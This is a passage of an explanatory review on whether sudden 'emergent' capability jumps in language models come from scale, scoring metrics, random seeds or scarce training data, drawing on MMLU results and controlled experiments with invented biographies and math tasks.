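# Forecasting AI capability jumps caused by scarce training data rather than model scale

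## What a capability jump is and what scarce data means

A capability jump is a rise in a language model's performance at some task, from near chance to clearly above it, over a narrow range of model size or training. Researchers usually call the result an "emergent ability". These jumps drew attention because skill at predicting text, the most basic measure of a language model, improves smoothly as models get larger. They also worried people because a jump in a dangerous skill would come with little warning. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that something the test requires was rare in the training text, and that models first learned it in the larger training runs.

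### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a token in English is about 0.8 words. The model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers used to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The parameters start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand, and developers find out what the finished model can do by testing it.

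Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is about 0.7 nats for a probability of one half and 2.3 nats for a probability of one in ten.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. It is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to the research institute Epoch AI, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

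Two common ways to get a pretrained model to do a particular task are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which in 2020 typically meant thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A few-shot test therefore mostly measures what the model learned in pretraining, while fine-tuning can teach it something new. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute when the model is used.

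### The 2022 definition and the MMLU curve

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Most researchers use this definition, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Taken alone, the definition would cover an ability that grew steadily with size. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues plainly meant both. On their graphs, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random, and nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

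The scale at which models begin to score above chance varies widely between tasks. GPT-3 reached this threshold on three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no model reached it before Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Wei and colleagues also argued that the threshold for a given ability can change. They listed 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter Google model scored near chance while a smaller, 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better, and they suggested better training data as one possible reason.

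The running example is one of their curves, for the exam benchmark MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which consists of practice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. One mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, and options A to D are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The few-shot prompt contains up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new question and "Answer:". The model's answer is the option letter it gives the highest probability.

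| GPT-3 parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | 25.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 24.9% |
| 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 26.0% |
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% |

Gopher and Chinchilla, two model families from DeepMind, show much the same pattern: chance level at around 10²² FLOP, well above it at 5 × 10²³. The shape is striking, but it rests on few points. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the curve cannot show whether accuracy shot up at one particular size or climbed steadily across the whole thirteenfold gap. The average also hides a wide spread. The largest GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, which means that on some subjects there had been no jump at all. (Leading models now score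 above 90% on MMLU. Its value here is that researchers have studied its early curve so closely.)

In the same 2020 experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets. It scored 48.9%, more than a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size. Even a version with 60 million parameters scored 29.3%. The comparison is imperfect because UnifiedQA writes out an answer and the scorer picks the option that overlaps with it most, whereas GPT-3 had to produce a letter. Still, increasing model size was evidently not the only way to score above chance. It is harder to tell whether the fine-tuning supplied practice with exam questions, knowledge, or some skill at working out answers.

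### Formats, facts and skills

Those possibilities correspond to three things that can be scarce in training text, and they call for different evidence.

A test format is the way a question is asked and the way the answer is expected. Brown and colleagues say that even people can find it hard to understand a task without an example. In their own results, format affected scores on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. The largest GPT-3 model got 76% right when it simply continued the text, and 86% when the passages were recast as fill-in-the-blank items with solved examples in front. The same change cut the smallest model's score by almost 20%, even though the passages and missing words were the same. MMLU's format requires the model to match the content of an option to a letter and then produce the letter. Experiments that vary only the format could test whether this requirement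 held down the early scores.

A fact is a single piece of information, such as where someone was born, that a model cannot work out by reasoning if the training text did not include it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues therefore study facts about invented people, each given a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They prompt the model with the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and check whether it completes the sentence exactly. Text that is dense in facts makes up a small part of real training data. They note that Wikipedia provides less than 0.1% of the tokens used to pretrain OLMo 2, an openly documented model family.

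A skill is a procedure that works on cases the training text never contained. The same researchers also trained models to calculate the slope of a line through two points, using new coordinates for every example so that recalling old answers would help little. GPT-3 showed the gap between fact and skill when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on the order of operations in arithmetic. It correctly spelled out the acronym PEMDAS (parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on), but answered 3 instead of 4 when given (1 + 1) × 2.

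Scarcity is hardest to measure for skills, because it is usually unclear which passages exercise a given skill. A name can be found with a text search, but there is no set word to search for when the skill is comparing two things by some value. Ordinary text also offers little practice in this skill, according to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026). In the OLMo 2 family, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned it during pretraining. The 13-billion-parameter model learned it after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model learned it sooner. A single exam question can require a rare format, a rare fact and a rare skill at once, and an examiner can't tell from a wrong answer which was missing.

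The scarcity that matters for capability jumps is the rarity of a particular item within the training text, and an item can be rare in a corpus of any size. The better-known worry is about the total supply of text. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that, if trends continue, developers will be training on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. The two kinds of scarcity can move in opposite directions, because a run that used up all public text would contain more examples of most rare things than any run before it.

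### Exposure and why it rises with scale

Exposure, E, is the number of tokens of a given item that a model has trained on. It equals the item's share of the training data, s, multiplied by the total number of tokens trained on, D, so E = s × D. Dividing E by the length of one example in tokens gives the number of examples. Text repeated during training counts each time.

In GPT-3's published data mix, Wikipedia had a 3% share, or 9 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The Wikipedia dataset held only about 3 billion tokens, so the training run went through it roughly three times (3.4 times in the published table, which uses unrounded figures). Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, had a 60% share but was so large that the run covered less than half of it.

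Suppose, for illustration, that a rarer kind of text, lettered exam questions, makes up one token in a million, and that each question is 100 tokens long. A training run of 300 billion tokens then includes 300,000 tokens of exam questions, or 3,000 questions. The developer next uses 100 times as much compute, split evenly between ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The data mix stays the same, so the new model trains on 30,000 questions. If it does well on an exam that the old model failed, the reason may be the extra parameters or the extra questions, and comparing the two models cannot separate these effects.

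Model size and exposure to data are not confounded everywhere. A simple version of the scarcity view has trouble explaining the running example, GPT-3. Every GPT-3 model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the largest had no more exposure to exam questions than the smallest. Wei and colleagues observe that many model families of the time held the training data fixed in this way. Within such a family, rarity can explain a jump only if larger models learn from fewer examples than smaller ones need. The amount of training data can differ between families, however. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion, at about the same compute, so by the six-times rule Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens. Both scored well above chance on MMLU, as one would expect if exposure can partly substitute for size, though two models are not much of a test.

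Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, put the problem exactly. They start from the standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L₀ is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. With unlimited text the last term vanishes, but the middle one keeps a small model's loss from falling below L₀ + A/N^α. If a larger model's final loss is above that floor, the small model could in principle match it by training on more text, but if it is below, no amount of text from the same mix will close the gap. They concede that the formula may not hold so far beyond the measured range, so they also added new tasks, at controlled frequencies, to the pretraining data of models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that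 were both infrequent and complex. On this account, size and scarcity belong to the same explanation, because a task's rarity determines whether it needs a large model.

A raw count of examples can also be misleading. In one run by Gu and colleagues, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each invented biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. The biographies made up a fifth of the data, which was too low a share for a model that small. Researchers therefore have to report the number of exposures and the share of the data separately, along with the model's size.

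### Why the cause matters for forecasting

The cause of a capability jump determines what someone predicting dangerous capabilities needs to watch. CSET stresses that sudden, unforeseen abilities leave less time to prepare safeguards. If jumps come from size alone, compute is a reasonable warning sign and small models are reasonably safe. If they come from the choice of metric, a finer score should show the gradual improvement early, and if chance between training runs plays a large part, one run is a poor guide to the next. If they come from scarce data, the forecaster would need to know how often the relevant material occurs in the training text, which developers often do not disclose, and a change in the data mix could bring a jump forward with no increase in compute. A small model that fails a test might also need only a modest dataset to pass it, which someone with far less money than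 a leading laboratory could supply. Failed tests are already weak reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend heavily on the prompt and the examples chosen, which makes it difficult to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous.

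## The views that scale, the metric or chance explains the jumps

Capability jumps have three main explanations other than scarce data. Some researchers hold that a model must be big enough, or well enough trained, before an ability can appear. Others think the jumps come from the metric used to score answers. A more recent group attributes them to chance, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce one model with an ability and one without it.

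### Scale and the loss threshold

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that there were few compelling explanations for the jumps they had collected, though they could see why size might matter for some tasks. A language model processes text through its layers in sequence, so a problem with many sequential steps may need many layers. A small model may also have too few parameters to store the facts needed for a general-knowledge quiz.

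The best example for the scale view is the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When GPT-3 failed it, Brown and colleagues suspected its left-to-right design and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design and its performance still jumped between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the change turned out to be unnecessary. Some techniques also worked only at larger scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

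Even Wei and colleagues thought size only partly explained the jumps. On questions in Persian, they concluded that a model needed both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters. They suggested treating a jump as a function of several correlated variables, including the model's error in predicting ordinary text.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) based their account on pretraining loss. They argued that size and compute are poor measures of how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, which they attributed to more training text and better filtering. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and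 was tested about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as pretraining loss fell. These tests covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, in English and Chinese. On the other four, all three main models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the math word problem set GSM8K, and a Chinese version of GSM8K. The smaller models, which had shorter training, stayed close to chance on all four.

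When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the results of the three main models fell on one curve, but plotting scores against compute gave separate curves on most tasks. Scores began to climb gradually once loss fell below 2.2 nats. RACE, a reading test, uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples much as MMLU does, yet scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues guess that MMLU is harder, since RACE supplies the article that each question is about.

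They wrote their account as a formula. If L is a model's pretraining loss and η is the emergence point (the level at which performance first leaves chance, here 2.2), then

performance above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f(L) rises as L falls. For a fixed number of training tokens, the standard formula for loss reduces to L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the error that remains at any size and N₀ is another fitted constant. Combining the two, a model leaves chance level only if

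N ≥ N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This offers an answer to the puzzle about GPT-3, whose models all trained on the same text. The largest reached a lower loss on that text than the others, and on this account only that model passed the emergence point. A smaller model such as Chinchilla can pass it by training on more text.

The experiment's weakness is that it used a single corpus. The English part was always 80.2% web pages, 10% code, 3.8% books, 3.8% Wikipedia, 1.6% academic papers and 0.6% question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange, so the experiment cannot show whether the 2.2-nat threshold depends on the abilities or on this mixture. If exam material made up a tiny share of the text, doubling it would hardly change the average loss, but MMLU scores might then rise above chance at a loss of 2.4. Du and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that losses from different corpora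 are not directly comparable. Their results do count against the simplest scarcity view, though. Of two models with the same loss, the smaller had trained on more tokens and so had seen more of every rare item, yet it scored no better.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied the training data to study how a model's loss on its training text relates to its loss on other tasks. The choice of data determined that relationship, while model size, tokenizer and architecture generally made little difference. Training loss may therefore be a good guide to loss on other tasks only when comparing models trained on the same corpus.

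An experiment by Elhady and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe, is a sharper counterexample. Elhady's team continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on Basque text. One version trained on Basque alone, and the other on Basque with 20% English mixed in. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque, but only the version with English jumped on Basque multiple-choice tests, by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. The Basque-only version had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. A defender of the loss account could reply that Du and colleagues measured loss over a whole mixture, and that the Basque-only model would probably have done worse on English text. That is fair, but it means that a single loss figure is not enough, since it matters which text the loss is measured on.

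### The choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that models improve smoothly and that all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look abrupt. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls steadily as models grow, so that p, the probability of the right token, rises steadily. If the answer is L tokens long, the examiner accepts only a perfect answer, and errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of success is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

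| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the exam score, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds 80 points, even though each change removes about 20 errors per 100 tokens. Token errors are not strictly independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but assuming they are gives a curve that looks a lot like the published jumps.

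Small tests make the effect worse. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets each token right 60% of the time would more likely than not score zero, and an examiner would conclude it had no ability. The same model would get about 60 right on a test of 10,000 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both points on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved steadily with size. When they kept right-or-wrong marking but generated many more questions, even the smallest models scored above zero. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps Wei had listed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and multiple-choice marking that gives credit only if the right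 option has the highest probability. This is weaker evidence if many of the tests used those two metrics to begin with. Finally, they created apparent jumps in image networks that got steadily better at recognising handwritten digits, by giving credit only for sets in which every digit was right.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper makes a weaker claim, that some reported jumps appear to be mirages and others may be real.

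The ten-token arithmetic does not apply to the running example, because an MMLU answer is a single letter. Multiple-choice marking still has a threshold, since a question counts as wrong until the right letter has the highest probability. But if the probabilities improved smoothly, some of MMLU's 14,042 test questions should cross that threshold at every stage, and the average score should rise gradually. A test of that size would detect even a small rise. Du and colleagues found that the bend at 2.2 nats remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores.

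They also give a reason to distrust some smooth curves. Earlier researchers measured how well models predict the text of the correct option and found steady improvement on almost every BIG-Bench task. But the models were also getting better at predicting the wrong options, and the two scores only began to diverge near the end of training. For most of training, the smooth curve measured the models' familiarity with that kind of text, which doesn't help them choose an answer.

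Berti and colleagues similarly object to counting token changes. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They list tasks on which scores jump even with partial credit, including French–English translation and a test on the periodic table. They also object to the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used to flag jumps on BIG-Bench, which required the total change in score to be at least 100 times the typical change between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5.

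The more basic objection is that real tasks are often all-or-nothing. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the Windows on Theory blog, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows smoothly with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A long chain of reasoning works the same way, because one bad step can ruin the rest. The jump in capability is then a product of the metric, but that isn't very reassuring, because the metric measures what people care about. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that there may be signs of progress before the jump, if someone knows which smaller steps to measure.

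### Chance between training runs

Almost everyone who plots ability against size trains one model at each size, because training is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first posted in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds, each with a different random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. On some tasks the results were bimodal, with one cluster of models that had learned the task, another that had not, and few in between. On this view, the jump in any one model is real, but scale changes the probability that a model learns the task, and that probability can change gradually.

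Their clearest example is addition. They trained small models, with 200 seeds at each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, so a model could succeed only by learning a method that extends beyond its training examples. To make this possible, the models wrote the answer backwards and had markers to keep the digits aligned. As size increased, the most common score jumped at one point. The average score rose much more smoothly, and the share of runs that got more than 20% right mostly did too. On a similar counting task with 250 seeds, the researchers could pick out one seed whose scores jumped as size increased and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line, so a study with one run per size could have reported either pattern.

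Chance did not explain everything. In the addition experiment, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the components that control which earlier tokens a model draws on). On the counting task, one-layer models failed on longer sequences however wide they were. So there was a minimum size, but it was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, which shows that the clusters did not depend on all-or-nothing marking.

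For MMLU, they could not afford to pretrain hundreds of language models, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They made 80 of these copies for each data mix and trained them further on news text with some MMLU practice questions added.

With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored close to 0%, far below chance, because they did not produce a valid answer letter at all. At 10%, the copies formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. Every copy of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored around chance or better at 10%, and the same two clusters appeared at lower shares of MMLU data. Loss on the MMLU questions, which is a continuous measure, also formed separate clusters. In a statistical test on the 10%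 mix, the probability that a single cluster would produce so uneven a distribution was below one in a thousand. Loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

This result supports the scarce-data explanation at least as well as it supports chance, though it is often cited as evidence for chance. Which copies succeeded at 10% depended on the seed, but the seed only mattered at certain data shares. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for limited capacity in small models, so luck matters most when there is only just enough data.

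The experiment also has limits as an explanation of the original MMLU curve. GPT-3's evaluators compared only the four answer letters, so a model that didn't understand the format would still have scored about 25%. GPT-3's rise from 26% to 44% therefore differs from a rise from 0% to 25%. And the copies were not independent training runs, because they kept most of the layers of a model that had already learned to answer such questions.

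A grammar experiment avoids that second problem because its models were trained from scratch. They had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("does") to the front, and a crude rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first ("doesn't"). The question examples in training fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. When 10% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, some of the 80 random seeds produced models that learned it and others produced models that learned the crude one. Even at 100%, a few models learned the crude rule. At 90%, the smaller three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy and seemed to have mastered neither rule, while most of the larger six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

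It is unclear how much luck matters in ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with benchmark scores that varied greatly between seeds even when the order of the data was fixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports much steadier average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. These findings are compatible because an average over many tasks can hide large swings on individual ones. In the second study, a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6 points, three times as much as the average. A study with three seeds could also easily miss a rare failure.

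Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the models. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The tasks were simple, such as completing a repeated string, continuing a numbered list, or working out which of two people in a sentence received something. On any one question, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The timing of this jump varied from seed to seed, and in some small models it never happened. Larger models made the jump earlier on average and more reliably. On the repeated string, all ten seeds succeeded at every size from 160 million parameters up.

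The jumps coincided with changes in attention. To repeat a string, for example, one head has to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Such patterns are called sparse because only a few earlier tokens matter. To test whether the patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy of a model that could do a task and imposed them on the copy saved just before it, changing nothing else. This closed most of the performance gap, so the earlier copy already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

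Artificial puzzles showed why such patterns are hard to find. In one, each output bit depended on certain bits of a 16-bit input. When 8 of the 16 mattered, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but it learned the puzzle in under 1,000 once the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits. Longer inputs made learning harder, and models with more attention heads did better. The researchers guess that each head searches for a useful pattern separately. If so, a larger model would have more chances to find one, which would connect chance with size. The evidence so far comes from elementary tasks and models with under a billion parameters, and it is hard to say whether passing a law exam depends on anything similar.

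Some abilities appear abruptly but at a predictable point in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has met earlier in the same text. A simple formula predicts the number of training updates before they appear from the batch size (how many passages the model processes per update) and the length of each passage. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 28%, and doubling the passage length cuts it by about a third. Averaged over three seeds, the formula fits closely, with an R² of 0.968.

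### What a forecaster could know in advance

Jumps are hardest to forecast if model size alone causes them. Forecasters can conclude from a chance-level score only that the task is a candidate for a future jump. Wei and colleagues counted dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and they could not predict which would jump next or whether some never would.

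The loss account is more useful, at least for abilities that some model already has. A developer could train a small model for a long time, note the loss at which it starts to score above chance on a given test, and use standard scaling laws to estimate how much compute a larger model needs to reach that loss. This works only while the data mix stays the same. It also can't predict an ability that no model has yet shown, because chance-level scores at a loss of 2.3 nats don't reveal whether the ability would emerge at 2.2 nats or not at all.

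On the metric view, forecasters can predict a great deal if they measure the right thing. Someone who knows that a task has ten steps, and that the success rate per step has risen from 60% to 70% to 80% in successive models, can use the table above to predict the coming jump. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend continuous metrics, or very large tests if answers are marked only right or wrong. Their method requires a list of the steps and a way to score each one. Such a list may not exist for a task that no model has yet done, which is why Windows on Theory expresses doubt that an exact forecast of a model's loss would reveal which new tasks it could do.

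If chance plays a large part, forecasters can only give a probability. If 20% of runs at a certain size would produce a dangerous ability, a developer who trains one model will usually not find it, and even five runs would all fail to produce it about a third of the time. Another laboratory could then follow the same recipe and get a different result. Training many small models would show the minimum size and how the odds improve, but nobody can afford to do this at the largest scale. Looking inside the model does not yet help either, because Baherwani and colleagues identified the important attention heads by comparing copies from before and after the ability appeared. The odds in the Qwen experiment also changed with the proportion of exam questions in the training data, so a forecaster who attributes jumps to chance would still need to know what the model trained on.

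## The view that scarce training data explains the jumps

On the scarce-data view, a small model fails a test because its training text contained too little of something the test requires, and a larger model passes because it can learn from a smaller share. The argument has four premises:

1. A test requires several separate things: a format, certain facts and certain skills. A model that lacks any one of them scores near chance.
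2. For a model of a given size, each item has a critical frequency, a share of the training data below which the model learns almost nothing of it.
3. The critical frequency falls as models grow.
4. Developers keep the data mix roughly the same from one model size to the next.

A rare item then keeps the same small share of the data while the critical frequency drops towards it. Once the critical frequency falls below that share, models start to learn the item, and a graph of scores against size shows a jump. This would also explain the jump within the GPT-3 family, since exam questions could make up enough of the data for the largest model to learn from them, but too little for the smaller models.

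### Smooth averages made of small jumps

An early version of the idea came from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, which a model has either learned or not, and that models learn the most frequently used units first. If the units are ranked by use, the probability that a piece of text calls on unit k is

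p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

so a few units are very common and a great many are rare. Suppose that a model needs τ examples of a unit to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of unit k, so the last unit learned is the one for which this number equals τ. Ten times as much data therefore adds a batch of new units, each rarer than the ones before. Extra parameters have a similar effect if every unit takes up the same amount of room. Each new unit improves fewer predictions than the last, so the average loss falls along a smooth power law even though every unit arrives abruptly.

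They tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd number. Some subtasks were much more common than others. Small networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

The pattern was less clear in real language models from the Pythia family, where the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size but the loss on most tokens fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many units at once. That may be right, but because their account can explain both abrupt and gradual curves, neither kind of curve is strong evidence for it.

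The averaging argument also counts against the scarce-data explanation of the jump in MMLU scores. The benchmark's questions call for thousands of different facts, which presumably vary widely in how often they appear in training data. If missing facts were the main obstacle, models should learn them a few at a time and the average score should climb gradually. The average would jump only if models gained something that nearly all the questions require. The ability to handle the lettered format is an obvious candidate, and a general skill at using the answer options would be another.

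### The demand to look at the training data

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in the position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, object that researchers use the word "emergent" loosely, with at least four meanings in the literature. One meaning, an ability that a model shows without having been trained for it, depends on what the training data contained. To establish that an ability is emergent in this sense, a researcher would have to show that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the model's answers. This is impossible for commercial models whose training data is secret. Even for open models, Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for relating a particular output to the amount and kind of evidence in the training text.

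They apply the same reasoning to Wei and colleagues' definition. If a small and a large model both trained on text resembling the test, the larger one should do better anyway, because it has more capacity to learn from that text. Writing new test questions does not rule this out, since a new question may closely resemble an old one, and searches for exact matches would miss it.

They also point out that scale and data grew together in the best-known models. Between Google's BERT in 2018 and PaLM in 2022, the number of parameters rose about 1,500-fold and the training text grew from 3.3 billion to 780 billion tokens. These arguments are about the burden of proof and don't show that scarce data caused any particular jump. Showing that requires an experiment that controls how often a given item appears in a model's training data.

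### Invented biographies in web text

Gu and colleagues wrote the rare data themselves. They gave each invented person a five-sentence biography. Every time a biography came up in training, they shuffled its sentences and picked new wordings from a set of templates, so a model could not succeed by memorising one fixed string. Guessing would get about 0.4% of the facts right. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of more than a trillion tokens of educational web text, and trained Pythia-style models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture.

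The test of model size used models of up to 410 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. At each mixing ratio from 10% to 40%, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly above 60%. The higher the ratio, the smaller the model size at which accuracy jumped.

They then held the size at 70 million parameters and varied the mixing ratio, training three models with different random seeds at each setting:

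| Biographies' share of the training data | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

A model with 410 million parameters, trained on data that included 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the data and about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar thresholds, though their training runs were short (2 billion and 1 billion tokens) and used far fewer biographies.

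The loss on the biographies, a continuous measure, also showed these jumps, so the choice of metric can't explain them. Chance seems to have played only a small part. Three seeds at one model size could miss an occasional odd run, but their results show nothing like the split between success and failure that Zhao and colleagues found.

Longer training hardly helped at low shares. At a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model failed despite some 3,000 exposures to each biography, and the 410-million-parameter model did no better after about 200. Above a 40% share, the training needed to reach a given accuracy rose in proportion as the share fell, but below 40% it rose much faster. According to the curves Gu and colleagues fitted, cutting the share from 30% to 25% multiplied the training needed for 40% accuracy by more than five. The critical frequency therefore works like a barrier in practice,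 though it may not be an absolute one.

The pattern also held for skills. In OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, the researchers replaced every document containing the word "slope" with clean examples of slope calculations. They again found thresholds in both model size and mixing ratio. In a typical run, a model trained on fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems solved 60% of randomly chosen ones, so it had learned a procedure. A second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, has about 10⁶⁰ possible inputs. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different lists.

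The lists made up less than one token in 10,000 of that model's training data, yet a 20% share had not been enough for the biographies. This is because the 20% was divided among 320,000 people, leaving about one token in 1.6 million for each, while every list gave practice in the same procedure. The relevant frequency is that of the individual fact or procedure, and a dataset's total share can be very misleading.

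Gu and colleagues made the same point by removing data. They trained a 410-million-parameter model with biographies kept at 20% of the training data, but included only some of the 1.28 million people, so each remaining person appeared more often.

| People kept | Share of the data per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
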